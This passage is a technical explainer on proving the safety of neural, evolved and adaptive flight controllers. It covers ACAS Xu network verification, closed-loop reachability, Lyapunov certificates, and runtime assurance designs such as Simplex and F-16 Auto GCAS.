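The x terms cancel, and the bound is exact without any splitting. This rarely happens in larger networks, because gaps between the line and the true value, such as the gap of 0.5 at z = 0, accumulate from layer to layer.

Most of the strongest current verifiers therefore alternate between bounding and branching. They compute bounds with lines, and if the bounds are too loose, they pick a unit that could be either on or off and treat the two cases separately. Each case has tighter bounds, which often settle other units too. The verifier drops the cases it has proved and keeps splitting the rest. At worst, the number of cases still doubles with every unit.

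### A 2-gigabyte table in 45 small networks

The standard aerospace test for verifiers comes from ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X that advises drones on turns. Its advice table took up more than 2 gigabytes, and the developers worried that certified aircraft computers would not have enough memory for it, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. The final version had 45 networks and needed less than 3 megabytes.

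The advice depends on seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are at the same height, and the previous advice. The designers allowed nine values for the time and five for the previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs and has six layers of 50 ReLU units. It scores five possible pieces of advice, and the system gives the one with the lowest score: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees a second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees a second.

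A network also gives advice for inputs that fall between the points of the original table, so comparing the two at every table point could still miss an error. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could check whole regions of inputs.

Reluplex treats verification as a search for a counterexample. It builds on the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear equations and inequalities, and represents each ReLU unit by two variables, one for its input and one for its output. During the search, these variables may temporarily not match as the ReLU function requires. Suppose the question is whether the two-unit network above gives a y of at least 0.5 for some x between 0 and 1. Reluplex starts with every variable at zero and raises y to 0.5. Because y is the sum of the two outputs, it also raises the output of ReLU(x) to 0.5. That unit's input is still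 zero, which doesn't match, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and x with it. The other unit's input becomes −0.5 and its output stays at zero. All the constraints now hold, so the search has found x = 0.5 without splitting any cases.

Reluplex splits a unit into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. On eight simple questions about two of the networks, Reluplex took at most 93 seconds each, while the best of five general-purpose solvers answered only three within four hours.

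They then checked ten properties:

| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores below a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2. Similar situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| 3 and 4. Intruder straight ahead: never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved for all |
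| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in other regions | 1 each | Proved |

The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 110 hours in total. The counterexample to property 8 was a real error, a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had already revealed. The developers planned to retrain the network. The 35 failures of property 2 occurred because the networks were biased towards repeating their previous advice, even when the intruder was far away. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, so the property was wrong.

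Katz and colleagues also note that Reluplex rounds numbers as it calculates. It monitors and corrects the accumulated error, but this doesn't strictly guarantee that a "proved" result is right.

### Nine years later

Verifiers have become much better since then. At the 2026 VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, three tools each answered all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The set included the property on which Reluplex had timed out. Each tool found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

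The main track had 3,373 questions about many kinds of network. The winner, a branch-and-bound tool called α,β-CROWN, answered 3,164 of them, or 94%. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

Other tools gave wrong answers. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one. For an aircraft, the dangerous mistake is a false proof, which the organisers can detect only if someone finds a counterexample. A tool named ACT answered "proved" to all 200 questions about image-recognition networks called vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN did so for 123. The designers of that set had filtered out questions with easily found counterexamples, so the organisers would seldom catch a tool that wrongly answered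 "proved". Ladner and colleagues name a long-term goal of requiring tools to produce proofs, which a separate, simpler program could then check. Research on generating such proofs is growing.

Rounding is another problem. Many verifiers are designed for exact arithmetic, but an aircraft's computer rounds at every step, and its result can depend on the order in which it adds numbers. If a network's output comes very close to the limit, the proof may therefore not hold for the network on board.

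### Safe advice, unsafe flight

Even a perfect verifier would not show that ACAS Xu keeps aircraft apart. Suppose an intruder is straight ahead and a network alternates between "strong left" and "strong right" every second. It never gives "clear of conflict", so it satisfies properties 3 and 4. But each turn cancels the previous one, so the aircraft weaves along its original course and hits the intruder. A network could also satisfy all ten properties but turn too late.

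To prove that the aircraft stay apart, engineers have to analyze the closed loop. In reachability analysis, a program takes a set of starting states and bounds the commands the network can give in them. It then applies the plant's equations to get a set that contains every possible next state, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets contains a forbidden state, the loop is safe for as many steps as the program computed.

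However, the computed sets are usually too large, and the excess grows. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees around zero and shrinks it by 10%, as in a dying oscillation. The starting states fill a square centred on zero. After one step they fill a smaller, tilted square. If the program can store only upright boxes, the box it draws around the tilted square is 27% wider than the original. The next step rotates the whole box, including the corners that no real state can reach. After eight steps, the real states fill a square 0.43 times as wide as the first, while the computed box is 6.9 times as wide. The box may well overlap a forbidden region even though the loop is safe.

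Programs can avoid this error by storing tilted shapes, which follow a rotation exactly. The network then becomes the main reason the sets are too large. If some states in a set lead to "weak left" and others to "strong right", the program must either cut the set in two and follow both parts, or draw one larger set around all the possible results. With five possible advisories each second, there are up to 9.8 million sequences after ten seconds. Most never occur, but the program must still limit its cuts to what the computer can handle without letting the sets grow too large to be useful. An earlier analysis of a simplified relative of ACAS Xu took 227 hours of processor time, even though both aircraft had fixed speeds.

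ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for verifying systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions, has a category for control loops with neural network controllers. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025), differential equations typically describe the system being controlled. This makes ARCH-COMP closer to flight control than VNN-COMP, where most questions concern a single pass through a network.

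### Backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analyzed the closed loop for the 45 networks by working backwards from collisions. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the advice, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies straight.

They also changed the system slightly by rounding the positions, speeds and heading to a grid before the network receives them. All states in one grid cell then get the same advice, so the program can run the network once per cell instead of bounding its output. This works for networks of any size or type if they have few enough inputs.

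The program starts with every state in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart. For each possible piece of advice, it calculates exactly where they must have been one second earlier. It keeps only the cells in which the network would have given that advice, then goes back another second. If no cells remain, those collisions can't happen. If it reaches a distance of more than 60,760 feet, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path from a normal encounter to a collision.

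A grid of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees gave 1,267,200 groups of collision states to check. The program usually found a path to a collision within a minute. When Bak and Tran replayed such encounters with the original networks and without rounding, the aircraft still came within 500 feet of each other.

In one encounter, a slow drone starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes within range, but it can't get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying encounter, the intruder is catching up from behind and the drone is already moving away from its path, but the network turns the drone back into it. In a third, the advice changes from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's direction passes from −180 to 180 degrees. These are the same direction, but they are at opposite ends of the network's input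 range.

The method also proved safety under narrower conditions. For drones flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. The proof applies to the system with rounded inputs, so an aircraft would have to round its inputs the same way for it to hold. At 964 feet per second, just below that range, there was a collision even without rounding.

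For comparison, Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random simulations. When both aircraft stayed at the same height, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. When the height difference was changing, the average was 0.07, so most batches contained none. By the 3/n rule, a batch with none would correctly put the probability below 2 in a million, even though dangerous encounters exist. The simulations also missed the more surprising encounters. In the same-height simulations, no drone that came too close was flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 882 feet per second.

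These results don't give the probability of a collision in real traffic, because the search doesn't account for how often each encounter occurs. They concern early prototype networks, not the equipment that authorities have approved. The analysis also doesn't show whether the compression caused the collisions or whether the original table would also have led to some of them.

### Keeping part of the table

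If the network only has to reproduce a table, engineers can store the table's answer wherever the network gets it wrong. Damour and colleagues built such a hybrid for ACAS Xu in 2021, and *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The designers divide the inputs into boxes whose edges follow the table's grid. For each box, a verifier checks whether all the advice the network can give there is consistent with the table. If the verifier can't confirm this, the designers store the box and its table entries in a "safety net". In flight, the software checks the safety net first and uses the network only if the current input is not in a stored box.

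Damour and colleagues first used a fast bounding tool, then used Reluplex and another solver on the boxes it left undecided. They covered 304,000 boxes, with both speeds fixed and the aircraft at the same height. Their two best networks agreed with the table in more than 95% of cases, and the safety nets took up only 162 and 39 kilobytes.

Christensen and colleagues studied which networks make the combined system smallest, using two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. They ran each candidate network on every point of the table's grid, about 39 million across the two versions, and stored the points it got wrong. They tested the networks on their own training data because the networks are meant to memorise it. Networks with three to five layers of 50 to 100 units worked best. They gave the right advice for at least 97% of the points, and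 the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for turns and more than ten times smaller for climbs and descents.

The networks for turns made more errors. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the cause is the jump in angles between −180 and 180 degrees. Bak and Tran had suspected the same cause for the third collision in their study. A possible remedy is to replace each angle with its sine and cosine, which don't jump.

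The 2026 guarantee is weaker than the earlier one in one important way, because Christensen and colleagues checked only the points on a grid, while Damour and colleagues checked whole boxes, including everything between the grid points. The Christensen table for turns has 41 values for each angle, so neighbouring values are 9 degrees apart on average, and real aircraft will almost always be between them. Software could round each measurement to the nearest grid point, but the advice would then be for a slightly different encounter.

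A safety net also needs a complete table of correct answers that is small enough to check. The full ACAS X tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the ones Christensen and colleagues compressed. No such table exists for Marquis and Farhood's drone, and a table with only ten values for each of its 40 inputs would need 10⁴⁰ entries. Even where a table exists, showing that the network matches it proves only that the network is as safe as the table.

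### Size, cameras and properties

Marquis and Farhood's simplest policy has 128 units, fewer than half as many as an ACAS Xu network, so current verifiers should be able to handle its size. Its 40 inputs are a bigger obstacle. Halving the range of each of ACAS Xu's five inputs gives 32 smaller boxes, but doing the same with 40 inputs gives about a trillion. To check a single command, verifiers can split units instead of inputs, but a method like Bak and Tran's, which needs a grid of states, is infeasible with this many inputs.

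A network that takes camera images has thousands of inputs. Verifiers can handle some very large image networks. In VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters. But such proofs cover only tiny regions of the possible inputs. Some of the 18 properties allowed only a single pixel to change. Another set of properties requires a network to still recognise an object when the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre, much less than an aircraft's vibration would move it.

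One way around this is to describe the scene with a few numbers. In a VNN-COMP benchmark about an aircraft that steers itself along a taxiway, an image-generating network feeds its images to the controller. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Nine tools answered all 60 questions about it. The proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, so if it never produces a puddle or a parked truck, they don't apply to a taxiway that has one.

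It can also be hard to write down the right property. Until 2026, VNN-COMP's standard language couldn't compare two runs of the same network, so an engineer couldn't directly ask whether bringing the intruder closer ever weakens the advice. A new version allows such questions. The engineer still has to decide when a command becomes dangerous, because full nose-up elevator might break the wings at high speed but be the only way out of a dive at low speed. If a simple limit is enough, such as 5 degrees of elevator above a certain speed, a line of ordinary code can enforce it without any proof about the network. Other requirements, such as never stalling, are easy to state but depend on many commands in succession, so engineers can't check them one command at a time.

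## Can a learned or evolved controller be given a proof of stability?

Stability depends on an unlimited sequence of commands, but a network verifier examines only one command at a time. A Lyapunov function proves stability by falling along every trajectory. Checking that it falls only requires looking one step ahead, so a verifier can do it. No general method can decide stability for every network, but programs have found Lyapunov functions for many particular control loops that contain a neural network, most of them much simpler than an aircraft.

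### Propose, check, repair

Many programs split the work between a learner and a verifier. The learner proposes a V that meets the conditions on a sample of states. The verifier then searches the whole region for a state that violates them. If it finds one, it adds this counterexample to the sample, and the learner proposes a new V.

In the earlier example, the next state is −3x for positive x and −0.25x for negative x, and the loop converges even though the first rule alone would diverge. A single ReLU unit can produce this loop, with the plant xₖ₊₁ = −0.25xₖ + uₖ and the controller uₖ = −2.75 ReLU(xₖ).

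Let V be ax for positive x and b|x| for negative x, and suppose the learner's sample contains only x = −1. The next state is 0.25, so V goes from b to 0.25a. The learner proposes a = b = 1, so V falls from 1 to 0.25. But the verifier finds that from x = 1 the next state is −3, and V rises from 1 to 3. The learner must now satisfy both 0.25a < b and 3b < a. It does so by keeping a = 1 and lowering b to 0.3.

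The verifier finds no violation this time. V falls from 1 to 0.9 starting from x = 1, and from 0.3 to 0.25 starting from x = −1. On each side of zero, V and its decrease are proportional to x, so these two checks cover every state. The loop is therefore stable, even though the first V failed the check.

The cycle might never end. Chen, Fazlyab and colleagues (2020) designed a learner that always proposes a function near the middle of those still allowed, so that each counterexample rules out a good share of the rest. In *Learning Lyapunov Functions for Piecewise Affine Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, they proved that the search succeeds after finitely many rounds if the valid functions fill a region with nonzero volume. In the example, with a = 1, any b between 1/4 and 1/3 works. If only one value worked, the proposals could keep getting closer without reaching it.

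### Replacing the network with inequalities

Quadratic-constraint methods instead describe each unit by inequalities that its input z and output y always satisfy. For example, the output of a ReLU unit always lies between 0 and z, so y(z − y) ≥ 0. The methods then look for a quadratic V that falls for every y the inequalities allow. The size of the problem depends on the number of units, not the number of linear regions. Chen and colleagues cite an extension by Yin and colleagues to plants whose dynamics are known only approximately.

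However, the inequality also allows behaviour the network never produces. In the example, it allows y = z for negative inputs too, which would make the next state −3x everywhere. That loop diverges, so no proof based on this inequality alone can succeed, although the real loop is stable.

Korda avoids this with an exact description of each unit: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. He also lets V depend on the units' outputs. In the example, with y = ReLU(x), the function

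V = 0.09x² + 0.91y²

equals x² on the positive side and 0.09x² on the negative side. From x = 1 it falls to 0.81, and from x = −1 it falls from 0.09 to 0.0625. To find such functions, his program tries to write V, and the amount by which it falls, as sums of squares plus terms built from the conditions on the units.

Korda requires V to fall at each step by at least the squared deviation. Adding up the falls shows that the squared deviations over an entire flight can't total more than V at the start, so the proof of stability also limits this measure of performance. The V above meets the requirement when multiplied by 36.4. Starting from x = 1, it then guarantees a total of at most 36.4, while the true total is 22.9.

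Korda tested the method on randomly generated loops with linear plants. On a laptop, solving took 46 seconds for 50 states and 10 units, and 59 seconds for either 30 states and 200 units or 10 states and 500 units. With 50 states and 100 units, setting up the problem alone took more than two hours. The method found a proof for every stable loop and for none of the unstable ones. He suggests that the worst case, in which stability is undecidable, may be a poor guide to typical loops.

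An aircraft would be harder, because its equations aren't linear. The search uses a matrix that grows with the degree of the polynomials. With 1,000 variables, that matrix has 1,001 rows for degree two and 501,501 for degree four. Engineers would also have to use polynomials to approximate the sines and cosines in the equations of flight.

### One region at a time

For some stable plants no polynomial V exists, however high its degree. Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo proved this for

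dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y

Here y always decays to zero, but x grows while y is above 1. If y starts at 10, x grows to about 810 times its initial value before it starts to shrink. If y starts at 100, x grows by a factor of about 10⁴¹. V must decrease throughout, so it must start higher than its value when x peaks, and no polynomial rises fast enough with y to satisfy this.

Yarbrough and colleagues used this plant to test Hyperlyve, which trains a ReLU network to serve as V. The verifier lists the network's linear regions and checks that V is positive at their corners. Within a region the slope of V is constant, so the rate at which V changes is a fixed weighted sum of the plant's equations. The program computes an upper limit on that sum, splitting the region into smaller pieces if the limit is too loose. One early candidate with eight units failed in 10 of its 16 regions. The verifier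 returns a counterexample from every failing region, so the learner can get many at once instead of just one. With two layers of eight units, and x and y both between −10 and 10, the search succeeded in about 8 seconds.

Two of the other test systems had neural controllers, which Hyperlyve took as given. It needed 11 seconds for a pendulum with two states. A robot arm with two joints, four states and a controller with four layers of 64 units took 53 minutes on a 64-core processor, close to the one-hour limit. Checking the finished V took less than two and a half minutes of that. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, the top two tools at VNN-COMP 2026, both ran out of time on the same check. Hyperlyve also handled epidemic models with up to ten states in 77 seconds or less, but these had no controller.

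Such a proof does not cover every state. Because computers round numbers, Hyperlyve skips a box around the intended condition, where every state variable is within a millionth of zero. Competing tools skip larger areas.

The more important limit is that a trajectory can leave the box chosen by the user, even though Hyperlyve has checked that V falls throughout it. In the example above, a start at x = 5 and y = 10 takes x past 4,000, far outside the ±10 box that the program checked. This plant does return to zero, but the check inside the box doesn't prove it. To be sure that the state stays inside, the engineer has to find the largest value c for which the whole region with V at most c fits in the box. The proof then covers only that region, which may be much smaller than the box.

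A program can also search for the controller and V together. In *Tropical Geometry-based ReLU Lyapunov Function and Controller Synthesis*, Wayment, Yarbrough and colleagues (2026) did this for four systems with two to eight states, with run times from 13 seconds to about 15 minutes. Their V is constructed to be zero at the intended condition and positive elsewhere, so the program only has to make it fall. But they first replaced each plant with a ReLU network fitted to 20,000 sampled states, and the proof applies to that network. The networks' typical error for the four systems was between 0.75% and 8.9%.

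Even a small error can matter near the intended condition, where V changes very slowly. For the epidemic models, Wayment and colleagues found that the fitted network was often not asymptotically stable there when the true system was. They fixed this by forcing the network to match the true linear equations at that point. The opposite error would be more dangerous, because the program could then prove that the model is stable when the aircraft is not.

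| Method | Plant | What the proof covers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints | Linear, possibly uncertain | The network and everything else the inequalities allow | Depends on units, not regions |
| Sums of squares | Polynomial | The exact network | 50 states with 10 units, or 10 states with 500, on linear plants |
| Hyperlyve | Smooth nonlinear | The exact network and plant, apart from a tiny box | 4 states with a neural controller, 10 without |
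| Joint design | ReLU approximation | The approximation only | 8 states |

A rigid aircraft has 12 states: three each for position, velocity, attitude and rotation rate. To study stability, engineers can often leave out position and heading, but they have to add states for the actuators, the delays and any memory in the controller. A model of pitching motion alone needs about four states, as many as the robot arm, so Hyperlyve may be able to handle it. Korda's largest examples have more states than a full aircraft model needs, but their plants are linear. None of these experiments combined the full nonlinear flight equations with a neural controller.

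### Evolved rules with two inputs

Some evolved controllers are easier to check than neural networks. Arnett, Cook and colleagues, in *Fuzzy Logic Controller Stability Analysis Using a Satisfiability Modulo Theories Approach*, studied a fuzzy controller that balances a one-metre rod upright. They had trained it with a genetic algorithm and expert knowledge. Its inputs are the angle error e and the rate r at which that error changes, each with seven overlapping categories, so it has 49 rules. Between neighbouring category centres, the torque is simply

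T = K₁e + K₂r + K₃er + K₄

with different constants in each of 6 × 6 = 36 cells.

Arnett and colleagues gave these formulas to Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. They used it to search for a state that violates a desired property. If the solver proves that no such state exists, the property holds for every state in the range.

The first property was negative feedback, which means that if the rod is off to one side and still moving away, the torque must push it back. Z3 proved this for all 36 cells. When the researchers deliberately reversed one rule, the solver found the faulty cell. Negative feedback doesn't guarantee stability, because a controller can push in the right direction but too hard or too late.

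To prove stability, the researchers proposed a V resembling the rod's energy. They found no violations on a grid of test points, but the solver Z3 found states in eight cells where V rises. This ruled out only that V, so the loop could still be stable. The researchers then ran 5,000 simulations from those cells, and the results suggested that it was.

They also tested a classical controller on the same rod, and its V failed too. In that case, it is possible to repair the proof by hand. With θ for the angle and ω for its rate of change, the loop is

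dω/dt = 3T + 14.715 sin θ, with T = −113θ − 7.6ω

and the proposed function was V = ½ω² + 334(1 − cos θ). At θ = 0.1 and ω = 0.01, this V rises slightly. A better choice is

V = ½ω² + 169.5θ² − 14.715(1 − cos θ)

which is positive except at zero and changes at the rate −22.8ω², so it never rises. It stops falling only while ω is zero, and the rod can't stay still at any angle but upright, so the loop is stable. The classical controller was fine, and the original V was the problem. The same approach might work for the fuzzy controller, because in its rule table a faster swing always meets at least as much opposing torque.

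Having few inputs helps because the cells are easy to list. They form a grid that an engineer can read directly from the rules, and each cell has a short formula. In a deep network, each unit's boundary can depend on all the inputs at once, so a program has to find the regions before it can check them. Austin's controller, with three categories for each of three inputs, would have only eight cells if it combined its conditions the same way. The hard part would be the plant, because his simulator has no simple equations to give the solver.

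The advantage disappears as the number of inputs grows. With seven categories and ten inputs, there are about 60 million cells. A tree of small rule sets like ALPHA's avoids this growth, but proving something about the whole tree still requires tracing how one rule set's output affects the next.

Arnett, Ernest and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Genetic Fuzzy System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Navigation*, studied a drone that has to reach a target within a safety corridor. Staying inside such a corridor, which Research Outreach describes as a virtual boundary set in advance, is a matter of safety rather than stability.

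### Controllers that keep learning

In a controller that adapts in flight, the weights change along with the aircraft, so they belong to the state too. Tiwari, in *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, analysed a neural design closely related to the one NASA flew on the F-15. Its network tries to cancel the effect of damage on the aircraft's rotation. For one axis, let e be the error in the rotation rate, I the error accumulated over time, and d the mismatch between the network's correction and the actual effect of the damage. Then

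de/dt = −pe − qI + d, dI/dt = e

where p and q are fixed gains. Tiwari chose the form V = e² + bI² and had a solver look for a value of b that works for all states. This is what he means by "bounded" verification: the program searches only for proofs of a chosen form.

Such a proof works because, with b = q, the terms containing I cancel and V changes at the rate −2pe² + 2ed. V therefore falls whenever e is larger than d/p. For roll, p is 4.95, so V falls whenever the error exceeds about a fifth of the mismatch.

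Tiwari's program proved that if the mismatch never exceeds 1, the error always comes back to 1 or below, whatever the damage or the network's initial weights. But the error can exceed 1 between these returns, and the proof doesn't limit by how much. The proof also assumes the network keeps the mismatch small, which is the network's whole purpose.

In a further analysis, Tiwari included how the weights change. He proved the loop stable, but the proof assumes that the damage and the basis functions (the signals that the weights multiply) stay constant. These signals can include the rotation rates, which change in every manoeuvre, and Tiwari calls the assumption strong. The equations also omit the delay between computers, which was one cause of the oscillation in the F-15's original network.

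Some adaptive controllers instead estimate the damaged aircraft's equations and then calculate commands from them. Tiwari found that a standard estimation method, recursive least squares, can fail even with perfect data. Suppose an output equals 2a + b, where a and b are measurements, and the estimate starts with both coefficients at zero. If b always equals −2a, the output is always zero. The wrong estimate already predicts zero, so it never improves. In a similar simulated case with random variations of 0.1% in the data, the estimate was still 10% off after 10,000 updates. Tiwari's model of an adaptive flight controller came close to this worst case, and scaling up the data made it learn faster.

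L1 adaptive control, which Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan introduced in the mid-2000s, is designed to guarantee performance while the controller is still adapting. It estimates disturbances very quickly but passes the correction through a filter that removes rapid changes before they reach the actuators. Under the theory's assumptions, engineers can calculate in advance how far the aircraft may stray from a reference response, and faster estimation tightens that limit. NASA flew the method on a jet-powered scale model of an airliner, and test pilots later flew it on a Learjet.

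Critics question how much of this is really adaptation. Take the plant dx/dt = −x + u + d, where d is an unknown disturbance. If the estimator is almost instantaneous, it knows d = dx/dt + x − u. A simple filter with speed w then sets the command by du/dt = −w(u + d), and substituting for d gives du/dt = −w(dx/dt + x). Integrating, and starting from zero, gives

u = −wx − w∫x dt

This is an ordinary proportional-integral controller with fixed gains, a type engineers have used for a century. Romeo Ortega and Elena Panteley made this criticism more generally. Petros Ioannou and colleagues warned that very fast adaptation can cause numerical problems and reduce robustness. The resemblance to a fixed controller could still help an engineer seeking approval, because classical methods can then give the controller's stability margins.

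### What the certificate leaves out

Once a program has found a Lyapunov function V, engineers can check it without trusting the program. They still have to check whether the equations used in the proof describe the aircraft.

If the equations leave out a delay, a bending wing or a slow actuator, the real loop can be unstable despite the proof, as the scalar LQR example shows for a delay. An engineer can include these effects by adding states, such as the previous deviation for a delay of one time step, but each added state makes the search for V harder.

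Most of these proofs also assume that the controller receives the true state. If a sensor reads one degree too high, the loop can remain stable but settle one degree too low. With noisy sensors, the aircraft may need a Kalman filter or another estimator, and the proof must then include the estimator's states.

The software may not carry out the equations correctly either. Thompson, Davies and Gundy-Burlet (2010), in *Hybrid Decompositional Verification for Discovering Failures in Adaptive Flight Control Systems*, tested a research version of the F-15's adaptive controller with varied gains. In slightly over half of 487 simulated runs, the output became "not a number", the result a computer gives for an undefined calculation. These failures did not occur without the neural networks. A program called a model checker ran out of memory on the full control loop, so the researchers gave it only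 the code for the roll network. It traced the fault to an exponential function with no check on the size of its input. The number e⁷¹⁰ is finite but too large for a computer's standard 64-bit format. Limiting the input removed the failures.

Finally, the proof holds only for the states that were checked. Arnett and colleagues checked their rod up to about 7 degrees from upright. If a gust pushes an aircraft outside the region where V is known to fall, the proof no longer guarantees that it will return, and the network's inputs may be unlike any in its training.

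## Can a proven backup make an unproven controller safe to fly?

Engineers can also use runtime assurance to limit the harm an unproven learned controller can do. They let the controller fly the aircraft, run a monitor alongside it, and switch to a trusted backup while the backup can still save the aircraft. The F-15's floating limiter and the X-62A's safety trips are examples, and the safety nets for ACAS Xu apply a similar idea to advice. The X-62A is still flying AI agents. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the aircraft used infrared sensor data to guide itself into intercept positions against a T-38.

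*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that the safety argument doesn't depend on how the main controller works. The controller can be a neural network, an evolved formula or a human pilot, and engineers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof.

### Acting in time

An aircraft 100 metres above the ground in a steep, fast dive hasn't hit anything yet, but it may be too late to pull up. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish states that break no rule at the moment from states in a safe set. If the backup takes over while the aircraft is in the safe set, the aircraft will stay there and never break a rule. The monitor has to switch to the backup before the aircraft leaves this set.

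Suppose an aircraft is diving at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, so it loses 100 metres of height every second. If the monitor, the switch and the elevator together take one second to respond, the aircraft drops 100 metres before its path begins to curve. The backup then pulls up at a net 4 g, roughly what remains of a 5 g pull after gravity. The path is part of a circle with a radius of

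v²/a = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 metres

and by the time the aircraft is level, it has lost another

1,020 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 metres

The monitor must therefore act above about 237 metres, plus a margin for error. If the aircraft is actually flying at 220 metres per second, it needs 275 metres of height. In a 60-degree dive at the original speed, it needs 683 metres.

### Simplex

The best-known design for runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture (unrelated to the simplex method used in Reluplex). *Certified Control* (2021) explains that the trusted controller takes over when the system reaches the edge of the region from which that controller can always recover.

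In one version, the software calculates at every time step where the learned controller's command would take the aircraft next. If that state is in the safe set, the software allows the command. Otherwise it switches to the backup, which always keeps the aircraft in the set if the aircraft starts there. So an aircraft that starts in the set never leaves it, whatever the network's weights are.

The hard part is finding the safe set. Engineers can get one from a Lyapunov function for the backup, but for a complicated aircraft it may be much smaller than the true safe set. Alternatively, an onboard computer can repeatedly simulate the backup's manoeuvre and check that it ends somewhere known to be safe. The manoeuvre might end with a drone hovering or an aeroplane circling at a safe height. Each check requires simulating only one path, but the prediction gets less accurate as the manoeuvre gets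 longer.

### Changing a command as little as possible

Simplex either accepts a command or replaces it completely. A barrier-function filter makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. The engineer defines a function h that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. This lets h fall while it is large, but not once it reaches zero. Of all the commands that satisfy the condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller asked for.

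Take the plant dx/dt = x + u again, with u limited to between −1 and 1, and suppose that x must never exceed 0.8. With h = 0.8 − x and α = 1, the condition becomes

u ≤ 0.8 − 2x

At a deviation of 0.2, the filter passes any command up to 0.4. At 0.5, if the network commands 0.3, the filter lowers it to −0.2. A Simplex switch would pass the 0.3 unchanged until the deviation had almost reached 0.8, and then apply the backup's command, which might be a full −1.

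At the edge, the filter needs a command of −0.8, which the actuator can supply. If the engineer had set the limit at 1.2, the filter would need −1.2 there, and the actuator couldn't supply it. The engineer therefore has to prove that every state in the safe set has an available command that satisfies the condition.

Neither design makes the controller any closer to optimal. With a gain of 1.1 and a starting deviation of 0.5, the controller always satisfies the filter's condition and would never trigger a Simplex monitor, yet its cost is 358% above the optimum. When the filter does intervene, it picks the allowed command closest to the controller's, which may not be the one with the lowest cost over the flight.

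### The standard

The standards body ASTM first published a standard for runtime assurance in 2017. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), is for uncrewed aircraft, though ASTM says parts of it may suit crewed ones. It covers any "complex function" that developers have not built to the usual aviation standards. Its examples include machine learning, genetic algorithms and fuzzy logic.

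Developers surround the unproven controller with an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. They must build these parts to the level of assurance the safety assessment requires. They must also work out where the monitor can detect trouble and where a recovery function can deal with it, and use the system only where the two overlap. If the monitor works at all speeds but the recovery function works only above 60 metres per second, the system gives no protection below 60.

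Developers also have to account for every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. In the dive, the aircraft loses another 10 metres of altitude for each extra tenth of a second.

ASTM warns developers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed controller. If a controller needs rescuing every hour and its backup fails once in 10,000 rescues, the result would be a catastrophe every 10,000 hours on average.

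### Ground avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is a Simplex design in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out while turning his F-16 at nearly 9 g, and the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

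According to Hobbs and colleagues, the system predicts the path the jet would follow if it began a recovery. It compares this path with stored terrain data plus a buffer, and takes over when the two meet. The F-16 version has only one manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull. The pilot gets control back once the jet is clear of the terrain.

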